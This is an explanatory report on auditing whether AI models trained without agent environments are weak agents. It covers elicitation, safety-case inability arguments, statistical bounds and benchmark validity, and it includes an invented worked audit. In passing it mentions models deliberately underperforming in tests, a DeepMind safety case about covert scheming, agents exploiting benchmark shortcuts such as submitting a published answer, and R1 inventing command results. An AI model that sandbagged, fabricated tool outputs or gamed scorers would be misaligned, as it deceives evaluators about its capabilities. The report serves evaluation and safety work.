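The lasting benefit is larger in web research. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built AgentFounder by training Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base on about 300 billion further tokens, most of them synthetic examples of planning, choosing tools and making decisions. They then fine-tuned both the original base model and the new one on three datasets. One of their tests, GAIA, consists of questions that an assistant needs tools such as web search to answer.

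| Fine-tuning data | BrowseComp, original base | BrowseComp, with agentic pretraining | GAIA, original base | GAIA, with agentic pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 26.9% | 31.4% | 67.0% | 72.8% |
| Set B | 28.6% | 39.9% | 71.8% | 72.8% |
| Set C | 24.5% | 38.8% | 68.9% | 71.8% |

The model with agentic pretraining did better with every fine-tuning dataset, but its lead on BrowseComp ranged from 4.5 to 14.3 points. An auditor who fine-tuned both models on only one dataset could report either figure, depending on the dataset. The benefit was smaller on GAIA, perhaps because the original base model already did well on it after fine-tuning.

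The original base model received no extra training in place of the 300 billion tokens, so this is not quite a twin study. The last 100 billion tokens also used a context length of 128,000 tokens, up from 32,000, so Su and colleagues' comparison has the same confound as stage 3 of the ASAP study. In a smaller experiment without the longer context, they trained the model on 50 billion tokens of their simplest data and fine-tuned it on set A. It reached 31.4% on BrowseComp and 72.8% on GAIA, the same as the full recipe with that set. The longer context therefore isn't needed for the gain, although extra training of any kind might still account for some of it.

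The simplest data pairs each question with either a plan and a proposed tool call or a reasoned answer. Su and colleagues produced it without running any tools, and it was enough to raise agent scores. A developer could train on such examples and still truthfully say that its data contained no trajectories.

The original base model's results also show how much ordinary agent fine-tuning can help. The general-purpose Qwen3-30B-A3B, from the same family, scored 0.5% on BrowseComp when Su and colleagues gave it tools. The original base model scored between 24.5% and 28.6% after agent fine-tuning. Agentic pretraining added less than that fine-tuning did. An auditor who saw only the 0.5% score might have thought the family had no aptitude for web research.

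At a smaller scale, *Youtu-LLM* (2025) compares a lightweight model before and after agentic mid-training, with the same short fine-tuning in both cases. Agentic mid-training raised scores by more than 6% on SWE-bench Verified and 4% on GAIA. The paper describes these experiments as preliminary.

### GPT-4 before and after post-training

In March 2024, METR published an early comparison of GPT-4 before and after post-training. It ran several versions of the model on 195 moderately easy tasks, such as repairing a misconfigured server, building a small web service and answering hard science questions with a browser. In METR's simplest scaffold, with an example of agent behavior in the prompt, the base model succeeded on 5 ± 2% of tasks. OpenAI's post-trained version from June 2023 succeeded on 30 ± 6%. The gain was about as large as the difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in METR's best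 scaffold.

METR then tried to improve the post-trained model further with better tools and prompts. It also had the model propose eight actions at each step, and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, picked the best. These changes raised the score to 38 ± 6%, but the gain was not statistically significant. METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to make a model a much better agent once its developer has competently fine-tuned it for agency.

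An agent-free model hasn't had that fine-tuning, so the 25-point gain is more relevant, but it probably overstates what such a model lacks. OpenAI's post-training also taught GPT-4 to follow instructions, which an agent-free reasoning model usually learns anyway. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model and expected that more work would have shrunk the gap. It also chose tasks difficult enough to reveal differences between these agents, but not so difficult that they would hide them, which may have inflated the numbers. The models are long obsolete, and today's base models may have been trained on far more agent data, but the study still clearly shows why a briefly prompted base model is a poor measure of what post-training can produce.

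### What post-trained models do differently

Qin and colleagues compared how two base models and their post-trained versions behaved. The base models ran with ASAP and the post-trained versions ran in the original SWE-agent, so the table compares complete systems.

| Measure | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, base | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, post-trained | MiMo-V2.5, base | MiMo-V2.5, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
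| Tasks solved | 34.23% | 49.40% | 37.70% | 74.00% |
| Ran tests | 85.90% | 96.80% | 76.80% | 99.77% |
| Made a valid new edit after a failed test | 31.80% | 63.78% | 28.28% | 57.27% |
| Explicitly submitted | 20.57% | 52.17% | 26.81% | 89.02% |
| Produced no patch | 22.63% | 13.04% | 34.67% | 1.60% |
| Changed exactly the files in the reference fix | 44.92% | 61.05% | 57.42% | 72.09% |

The base models already tested their work in most runs, and they differed most from the post-trained versions in what they did after testing. After a failed test, the post-trained versions made another valid edit about twice as often, and they were far more likely to finish by submitting. This fits Zhu and colleagues' finding that agent training helps most after a mistake. MiMo gained more at least partly because its post-trained version almost always produced a patch.

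These measures can help an auditor work out why an agent-free model falls short of its baseline. If the model reads the right files but never edits them, a scaffold that prompts it to make an edit may close much of the gap. If it edits readily but rarely changes the right files, the problem may be its understanding of the code.

In a separate experiment, Qin and colleagues fine-tuned four base models on the same 70,000 examples and ran them in SWE-agent without the ASAP adaptations. The results give a baseline between a base model and a finished product. Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 19.60%, up from 7.38% with ASAP before fine-tuning, and Gemma4-26B-A4B scored 18.70%, up from 7.12%. The two stronger models, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, gained only about 3 points each. ASAP had therefore elicited nearly as much ability as light fine-tuning did in the stronger models, but much less in the weaker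 ones. This suggests that a prompt-based score may underestimate a weak-looking model more than a strong-looking one.

### Reasoning training without agent training

A developer who trains a reasoning model without agent environments would most like to cite METR's 2025 *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* as a comparison. DeepSeek built R1 from the same base model as its chat model V3, adding extensive reinforcement learning for reasoning. METR ran R1 on 76 tasks at a command line and estimated that it would succeed half the time on tasks that take human experts about 35 minutes. The estimate for V3 was about 33 minutes.

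R1 was a much better reasoner than V3. It scored 30 percentage points higher on LiveCodeBench and 38 higher on Codeforces, which both test competitive programming, but only 7 higher on SWE-bench Verified. On RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research tasks, it did about as well as V3 and GPT-4o, but much worse than o1. So a large improvement in reasoning can leave a model's skill as an agent nearly unchanged.

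METR's results don't show that R1 would have stayed a weak agent. R1 didn't support tool calls natively at the time, so METR told it to write commands in marked blocks of text. R1 sometimes made up the result of a command that had never run, sent several commands when METR had asked for one, or failed repeatedly to debug its own code. In less than a week of elicitation, METR noticeably raised R1's score on its development tasks, and it speculated that basic post-training for agency could improve R1 significantly. METR also found a much larger gap between GPT-4o and o1-preview than between V3 and R1, so reasoning models don't all show the same pattern.

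DeepSeek's later models allow a looser comparison. In the results that Su and colleagues collected, an updated R1 scored 8.9% on BrowseComp, while DeepSeek-V3.1, which puts more emphasis on agentic skill, scored 30.0%. On Frames, whose questions require combining several facts, the two were nearly level at 82.0% and 83.7%. A general difference in reasoning would probably have shown up on both tests. But V3.1 is newer and has other changes, and the published scores may come from different set-ups, so agent training isn't the only possible explanation for the BrowseComp gap.

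*Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning* (2026) offers a more controlled comparison, starting with reinforcement learning on mathematics and then adding practice in games. Mathematics accounted for most of the improvement on general reasoning tests. On ALFWorld and WebShop, which were not used in training, the best of the four versions combined mathematics with games and the paper's own reward method. Practice in simple games may therefore carry over to other environments, so a developer who wants an agent-free model has reason to be wary of using games as reasoning exercises. Both tests are short and simple compared with fixing a bug in a large repository, so the result gives little evidence of how far the benefit extends.

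### The share of the gap closed

One number can summarise how far elicitation brings an agent-free model towards its baseline:

share of gap closed = (elicited − unadapted) / (agent-trained − unadapted)

The elicited score is the model's score with the best prompts and scaffolding, and the agent-trained score is the baseline's. The share is 0 if elicitation doesn't improve the model's score and 1 if it raises it to the baseline's.

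Qwen3.5-35B-A3B is one of the few models with published figures for all three. Yu and colleagues report 20.2% for an unadapted run of the base model and 69.2% for the post-trained version. With ASAP and OpenHands, Qin and colleagues raised the base model to 39.23%. The share is

(39.23 − 20.2) / (69.2 − 20.2) = 19.03 / 49.0 ≈ 39%

This is only an illustration, because the three scores come from different set-ups and the elicited score includes help from ASAP's borrowed opening steps. Changing the source of only two of the scores changes the result a lot. Qin and colleagues measured 49.40% for the same post-trained model in SWE-agent, almost 20 points below the figure Yu and colleagues use.

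| Elicited score | Agent-trained score | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| 34.23% (SWE-agent) | 69.2% | 29% |
| 39.23% (OpenHands) | 69.2% | 39% |
| 34.23% (SWE-agent) | 49.40% (SWE-agent) | 48% |
| 39.23% (OpenHands) | 49.40% (SWE-agent) | 65% |

The 48% figure is the most consistent of the four because the elicited and post-trained scores both come from SWE-agent, but its starting score of 20.2% comes from another study. In an audit, one team should measure all three scores on the same tasks, with the same token and step limits.

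The share also depends heavily on the unadapted score. If a stricter tool format had reduced Qwen's unadapted score to zero, the same elicited score of 39.23% would have closed 57% of the gap to 69.2%, even though the model would have been no more capable. When the gap is small, the share is mostly noise. If a model scores 20% unadapted, 23% after elicitation and 25% after agent training, the share is 60%, but an error of 2 points in the elicited score could make it 20% or 100%. The auditor should always report the three scores beside the share.

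### When a large gap remains

If elicitation closes 39% of the gap, the remaining 61% may be skill that the model lacks or that the auditor failed to bring out. The formula doesn't distinguish between the two. A developer who stops elicitation early will therefore close a smaller share of the gap, and can present that result as evidence that leaving out agent data worked.

The Qwen base model solved 61.80% of tasks in OpenHands within eight attempts, not far below the post-trained model's 69.2% on a single attempt. This suggests that much of the gap on single attempts comes from the base model being unreliable on tasks it can sometimes solve. The post-trained model would also gain from eight attempts, so the auditor needs its pass@8 score as well before concluding that the two can solve nearly the same tasks.

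Fine-tuning a copy of the agent-free model on a few dozen trajectories provides further evidence, because the copy's score can be compared with those of the original model and the agent-trained twin. Suppose the original scores 5% unadapted and 20% with the best scaffold, while the twin scores 50%. If 50 trajectories raise the copy to 45%, and the controls with scrambled trajectories and a weaker model rule out most other explanations, the scaffold probably missed much of the model's latent skill. If several thousand trajectories raise the copy only to 25%, the model more likely lacks something the twin learned, although a poor training set could give the same result.

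The auditor can also target the behavior that separates the two models. In Qin and colleagues' comparison, that would mean changing the scaffold so that the model always attempts another edit after a failed test. If the agent-free model's score then jumps, the gap was partly due to elicitation. If its additional edits are still wrong, it needs better judgment about the code or how to interpret the test output. The agent-trained baseline should get the same change, because the new scaffold may help both models and leave the gap as wide as before.

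## What an auditor can claim from the results

Each of these tests produces a score for one version of a model, in one set-up, on one set of tasks. The claim that the model is a weak agent is much broader, so it needs an argument that connects it to the scores. Industries such as aviation and nuclear energy make this kind of argument in a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system's risk is acceptable. Here the auditor would make an inability argument, which is an argument that a system couldn't cause a given harm even without safeguards.

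### The premises behind "weak agent"

*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) builds an inability argument in steps. A red team lists ways the model could cause unacceptable harm. It then designs safe proxy tasks, chosen so that a model that fails them couldn't carry out the harmful plan either. In one example, the harm is an AI system that earns money and copies itself across the internet, and the proxy task is to set up an account on the job marketplace Mechanical Turk. If the model fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning, the developer concludes that it can't carry out the plan.

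*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works through this argument in detail for cyberattacks. It also lists "defeaters", reasons a step in the argument might fail. One is that evaluators may have an incentive to choose tasks the model does badly on, so an auditor should settle the tasks and the pass mark before running any tests.

For an agent-free model, the argument needs four premises, and the first is that the tasks represent the threat. SWE-bench Verified consists of small repairs to Python code, so failing it is poor evidence that a model couldn't run an online fraud. METR acknowledges that even its own task suite, built to evaluate dangerous autonomy, is only loosely linked to particular threats.

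The tasks can also test for a skill that the harm doesn't require. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines Google DeepMind's published argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims of its own. DeepMind assumed that a model would need the stealth of the most skilled humans. Barrett and colleagues point to the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, in which a faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows systems without any stealth. Similarly, a model that fails most bug-fixing tasks could still do serious damage with one bad command on an important server.

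The auditor's elicitation also has to be at least as good as that of the people who pose the threat. Goemans and colleagues accept limited elicitation when the threat comes from unskilled users, but want the best available methods when it comes from sophisticated ones. They warn that a nation state may have better fine-tuning data than any evaluator.

The model has to have been trying, which would not be true of one that deliberately underperformed in tests.

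Finally, any later improvement has to fit within a stated margin. Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring this margin with easier versions of the task. If a model can't fix the SymPy bug even when shown the faulty lines, it is far from fixing the bug alone. If it fails only at finding the file, a better search tool might be enough for it to succeed.

All four premises have to hold, so small doubts about each one add up. A developer who is 90% sure of each premise, and whose doubts are independent, can be only about 66% sure of the conclusion.

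### What zero successes in 500 attempts shows

Suppose a model attempts 500 tasks once each and solves none. If its true success rate on such tasks is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^500. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/500) ≈ 0.6%

If the true rate were any higher, the model would have solved at least one task more than 95% of the time.

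A success rate of 0.6% isn't negligible for someone who can keep trying. At that rate, 100 independent attempts have a 45% chance of producing at least one success, and 1,000 almost always produce one.

The calculation also assumes that the 500 attempts are independent. If an auditor instead makes ten attempts at each of 50 tasks and all 500 fail, the average success rate on those 50 tasks is still below about 0.6%. But the model might be able to solve a few other tasks of the same kind every time. The upper bound for the wider set of tasks is about 6%, because the auditor has sampled only 50 of them.

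An auditor who keeps checking the results and stops when they look good needs a more conservative bound. In METR's (2024) example protocol, an evaluator trying to show that a model is below some threshold repeats the whole task suite until the 95% interval is below it, with a correction for early stopping. One simple correction divides the permitted 5% error by the number of planned checks. With five checks, zero successes in 500 attempts gives an upper bound of 0.9% on the success rate instead of 0.6%.

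All these bounds apply only to the combination of weights, prompt, scaffold, tools and limits that the auditor ran. More runs of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base in JSON would have measured its 4.33% score more precisely, but they would not have revealed that it scored 33% in another format. A fine-tuned copy differs even more from what the auditor tested, because its weights are different.

To make a statistical claim about untried scaffolds, the auditor would have to sample scaffolds as well as tasks. If 59 scaffolds drawn at random from all those that users will ever build had failed, the auditor could be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the total would work. But nobody can sample scaffolds that don't exist yet, and attackers copy the best scaffold they can find rather than choosing one at random. Extending the results to untested configurations therefore depends on a judgment about how thorough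 the search was, which guidelines on elicitation try to standardise.

### METR's procedure and its safety margin

METR's elicitation guidelines, the source of the division into spurious, real and tradeoff failures, are meant to produce a score that reflects what a model could do after a plausible amount of further work, without the evaluator having to do all that work. The evaluator starts with at least basic fine-tuning for following instructions, using tools and acting as an agent, and provides the best scaffold available. The evaluator then works repeatedly on development tasks, fixing every spurious failure and trying to fix the other common ones. The evaluator can stop after dealing with all the major types of failure, or with the five most important if new types keep appearing.

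On the test tasks, the evaluators correct only spurious failures and any types of failure they had already decided to patch. In the report, they must then explain every run that fell short of the best possible score. They must also declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that their safety margin is large enough. METR suggests checking both declarations afterwards by asking another team to try to beat the score.

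An auditor who followed these guidelines exactly would not learn whether a model trained without agent environments is a weak agent as shipped, because the first step adds the agent training that the developer left out. Before that step, the auditor has to test the original weights, both without adaptation and with a scaffold fitted to the model.

According to METR, success rates should be close to 100% on the easiest tasks and fall smoothly as tasks get harder. A low rate on easy tasks suggests poor elicitation. If the score drops after evaluators exclude or repeat runs they consider spurious, METR treats the drop as evidence of gaming.

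The safety margin covers improvements that come after the test. METR's protocol adds an allowance to the measured score for what, say, some months of further elicitation could bring. It groups tasks into levels by how long they take a person. Level 0 tasks take one to four minutes, and the tasks in each later level take four times as long as those in the one before. Adding up the success rates on all the levels gives L, and the overall score is

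H = 4^L / 60 hours

If a model succeeds on 90% of level 0 tasks, 60% of level 1, 30% of level 2 and 10% of level 3, L is 1.9 and H is about 14 minutes. METR's estimate of 35 minutes for DeepSeek-R1 uses a different measure from H.

METR estimated the allowance from its GPT-4 experiments, in which post-training added 25 points and METR's own later work added 8. If the model in the example gained 8 points on each of its four levels, its score would rise from 14 to about 22 minutes. A gain of 25 points, capped at 100%, would raise it to 45 minutes. The 8-point allowance suits a model that already has competent agent training, but 25 points is more realistic for a model trained without agent environments if anyone can fine-tune it.

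METR judged in 2024 that if a model's measured score was below one hour, keeping, using or deploying it, or building one with four times the computing power, was unlikely to carry more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe. METR called this bound very conservative but warned that the science was at an early stage.

### What official guidance requires

The most specific official text is the Safety and Security chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Yoshua Bengio, who proposed the Scientist AI, chaired one of its working groups. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as voluntary and as the clearest account so far of the tests the EU expects from developers of the most advanced models.

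The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, summarises the requirements in *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Companies that sign the code must use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and minimise the risk of underestimating a model. The methods must match what people who might misuse the model could do and how the developer expects people to use it. Examples include scaffolding, tools, prompts, fine-tuning and changing how much computation a model may use on a task.

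A signatory therefore can't rely on an unadapted run alone if skilled programmers, or people who hold the weights, might misuse the model.

Many developers of agent-free models may fall outside these rules. The experts who led the drafting of the chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to it, according to their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The underlying law presumes that a model is covered if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement was due to start a year later (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

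In Britain, AISI sets a similar standard for its own work, which is to test models at the upper limit of their abilities.

### When a score is too high

Most of the errors discussed so far make a model look weaker than it is, but others inflate its score. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark's protocol valid if a model can succeed only by using the skill the benchmark is supposed to measure. The protocol includes everything the agent can read, change or get feedback from during a run, as well as the scoring.

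A result is invalid only if the protocol exposes a shortcut, the agent uses it, and the scorer gives credit for the result. In one case, a task asked for an efficient sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts any list of a given length in order. The best known solution, with 60 comparisons, was already public. The agent submitted it without any sign of searching for one and received full marks. If an agent opens a file of answers but doesn't use them, its score still reflects its skill.

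The size of the error is

G = score with the shortcut − score without it

Shao and colleagues used a language model to search 2,385 recorded runs from 15 agent benchmarks for the three links, and checked its findings against the run records. In one benchmark, FrontierScience, they found signs that shortcuts were exposed and used in 67.0% of runs. Where they could compare scores with and without the shortcut, it inflated them by 0.45 to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. Those comparisons come from runs where something had gone wrong, so they don't show how much a typical score is inflated.

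Inflated scores can lead an auditor to reject a true claim of weakness. If a model's score falls from 22% to 9% without internet access because it can no longer download fixes, 9% is the better measure of its skill at repairing code. Inflation can also make the agent-free model look weaker by comparison, because an agent-trained baseline is probably better at finding answer files and published solutions, so its score may rise more. The auditor should close the same shortcuts for both models.

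A developer could also abuse this argument by dismissing real successes as cheating. In its guidelines, METR therefore asks for specific evidence of memorisation, such as long passages copied from a known solution, before anyone excludes a task with a high score.

### A worked audit

All the numbers in this example are invented. A developer has post-trained another company's base model for reasoning. It plans to offer the model through an API and publish the weights six months later. It claims the model solves fewer than 25% of Python bug fixes that take a programmer less than an hour, and that this holds as shipped, with the best prompting and scaffolding, and after fine-tuning on up to 200 trajectories. The auditor has 100 development tasks and 500 held-out tasks, all newer than the model's training data.

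| Test | Invented result |
|---|---|
| Training records | No agent runs in the developer's post-training data; no mixture table for the base model |
| System checks | All known correct fixes pass; a reference model scores 59%, against an expected 60% |
| Unadapted run | 0 of 500 tasks; 70% of runs end on an unreadable action |
| Scaffold fitted over 80 hours, with generic worked examples | 85 of 500 tasks (17%) |
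| The same, after repairing spurious failures and rerunning | 100 of 500 tasks (20%) |
| Takeover at the decisive step, 32 attempts | 44% of tasks |
| Continuing after an inserted mistake | 8% of tasks; agent-trained baseline 30% |
| Fine-tuning on 50 trajectories | 24% |
| Fine-tuning on 200 trajectories | 33% |
| Fine-tuning on 200 scrambled trajectories | 21% |
| Smaller model from the same family, before and after 200 trajectories | 4% and 7% |
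| Agent-trained baseline: a copy of the model with full agent training | 52% |

The training records support only the claim that the developer kept agent runs out of its own post-training data, because nobody can say what data the base model was trained on.

The model is a weak agent as shipped. Its success rate in the standard scaffold is below about 0.6%, and the system checks make a fault in the test program unlikely. But most runs ended on a format error, so an auditor can learn little from this result about how well the model could do with a better interface.

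With a fitted scaffold, the model solves 20% of tasks (95% interval about 17% to 24%). The top of that interval is just below the developer's limit of 25%. If another team later gained 8 points, as METR did with GPT-4, the score would be 28%. The auditor can confirm that the model stayed below 25% through 80 hours of work, but not that it would remain below 25% after allowing a reasonable margin for later scaffolds. A claim of "below 30%" would leave room for an 8-point gain.

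The takeover result is evidence that the model has ability that has not yet been elicited. The model can often write a correct fix once another agent has done the search and diagnosis, but it rarely recovers from a mistake.

The claim about further training is false, because the model solves 33% of tasks after fine-tuning on 200 trajectories, with an interval of 29% to 37%. The result for 50 trajectories is too close to 25% to decide. Reaching 25% therefore takes at most 200 trajectories and possibly as few as 50. Training on scrambled trajectories added almost nothing, so learning the format was not enough. The smaller model gained little from the real trajectories, so the tested model probably had much of the skill already.

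The baseline reached 52%, so leaving out agent training made a real difference. The fitted scaffold closed 38% of the gap between the unadapted run and the baseline. These results help explain the weakness but don't change any verdict, because the developer's limit was a fixed 25%, not a comparison with the baseline.

The auditor could sign a statement like this: "On Python bug fixes that take under an hour, with a shell and no internet access, the model solved 20% of 500 new tasks after 80 hours of work on the scaffold. Fine-tuning on 200 trajectories raised this to 33%. We could not establish whether the base model had trained on agent runs." The developer could use this statement to support the API release if the API doesn't offer fine-tuning, but couldn't cite the model's weakness to argue that publishing the weights is safe.

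### Which results support which claim

The same reasoning applies to other combinations of results. In this table, "supported" means supported on the tested tasks and within the stated effort, and "high" means above the limit in the developer's claim.

| Pattern of results | Weak as shipped | Weak with the best prompting and scaffolding | Weak after a little further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low unadapted score, no other tests | Supported | Untested | Untested |
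| Low unadapted score, but the reference model also scores far too low | Not supported; repair the test system first | Untested | Untested |
| Low unadapted score, high score with a fitted scaffold | Supported | Refuted | Refuted |
| Low scores in both, no fine-tuning | Supported | Supported | Untested |
| Low scores in both, but strong results at single steps | Supported | In doubt; continue work on the scaffold | Untested, and probably false |
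| Low scores in both, high score after a few dozen trajectories | Supported | Supported, but the skill may be latent | Refuted |
| Low scores throughout, while the same trajectories turn a comparable model into a good agent | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| High unadapted score, with shortcuts ruled out | Refuted | Refuted | Refuted |

A high score with a fitted scaffold also refutes the claim about further training, because anyone who can train the model can use the scaffold too. In the row where scores stay low throughout, the comparable model shows that the trajectories and training method work.

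### What the auditor needs access to

An auditor who sees only ordinary outputs can run the model unadapted, try prompts and scaffolds, and do takeover tests. They can then claim at most that the model stays weak under a stated amount of scaffolding work. An auditor with a hosted fine-tuning service can also make a claim about further training, but only for the methods the service offers. METR gave this limit as a reason its GPT-4 experiments might understate the possible gains. The auditor needs the weights to test other training methods, or reinforcement learning in their own environments.

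An auditor can't tell from a model's weights what it was trained on, so they need the training records to confirm that its training was agent-free in any sense. Without those records, they can still report that the model performs poorly as an agent. If the developer also withholds the weights, the auditor can report only how the model behaved in the scaffolds they tried.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), signatories of the EU code must bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is demonstrably as safe as an earlier one or they can't find any evaluators after a reasonable effort. Evaluators should get adequate access, which can go beyond chat to include the model's internal activations, its raw scores for each token, its reasoning text, and the versions with the fewest safety measures. Those versions matter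 for agent tests because refusals can hide a model's skill.

The auditor also needs a description of what the developer will deploy. Barrett and colleagues couldn't tell whether DeepMind's argument covered only the language model or also its scaffold, long-term memory and tools. If a developer ships a model trained without agent environments and later adds a code interpreter, the deployed system is no longer the one the auditor tested. Barrett and colleagues' six reviewers spent about four person-months on published material and had little contact with DeepMind. They recommend that when evidence has to stay confidential, the developer should at least disclose that it exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, let trusted reviewers see it.

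### Whether testing can show that a capability is absent

Clymer and colleagues think an inability argument can stand alone if the margin is large. Their example is GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Nobody can rule out every future scaffold for it, but it is so far from being dangerous that this hardly matters. Similarly, METR's template for less advanced developers accepts simple benchmarks as rough proxies for dangerous skills, because the thresholds are low enough to leave room for error. Bounded claims are also practical. Developers will release models with or without perfect evidence, and METR designed its protocol so that a small team could finish it in about a month.

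Barrett and colleagues are more sceptical. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks top human-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support for the same claim about deployment. Drawing on other safety-critical industries, they argue that behavioral tests alone can't justify a very high-stakes decision. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), a later reworking of DeepMind's argument, relies mainly on controls around the model and says there is a strong case for dropping the inability part. Redwood Research adds that a developer probably can't substitute for the whole machine-learning research community, which will keep finding better ways to use a published model.

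No set of tests can prove that a model lacks agentic ability, but many decisions don't require proof. If a hosted model turns out to be a better agent than the audit found, the developer can restrict it, so it may be enough to claim that its ability is below a given limit, with a modest margin. This argument is much weaker for publishing the weights of a strong reasoner. GPT-2 was weak at everything, whereas a reasoning model trained without agent environments is deliberately strong at many of the skills an agent combines. Kimi-Dev needed only 100 trajectories to become a usable agent, although its mid-training had included simulated agent runs. A weekend of fine-tuning may be enough to bring a strong reasoner to that limit, in which case the developer needs some other reason to think that publication is safe.

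### When to test again

Every audit needs an expiry date and a list of events that would invalidate it sooner. Goemans and colleagues want each safety case to come with a written protocol for revising it. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which draws mainly on the EU code, shows how a developer might write down its testing rules. The August 2025 version requires either a light or a full evaluation at fixed trigger points during development and deployment.

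For an agent-free model, the auditor should test again when:

- the developer changes the weights, or adds tools, memory or longer limits
- access widens, for example from an API to hosted fine-tuning or published weights
- someone publishes a scaffold, training method or set of trajectories that greatly improves a similar model
- outsiders report that the model can do something the audit found it couldn't
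- a fault turns up in the benchmark or the test program

Shao and colleagues likewise recommend repeating their check for shortcuts whenever the tasks, agents, scaffolds or scoring change. The auditor can reduce the work by saving the original weights and task set and running only the new scaffold or training method on them. If the score barely changes, the auditor can keep the earlier claim until the next check.

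Retesting protects people only if the developer can act on the result. Goemans and colleagues point out that nobody can effectively withdraw an open model, because others will have copied it. A developer who plans to publish weights therefore needs a margin, set before release, that is large enough to cover years of improvements by other people. A developer who keeps the model on its own servers can start with a smaller margin and retest every few months.
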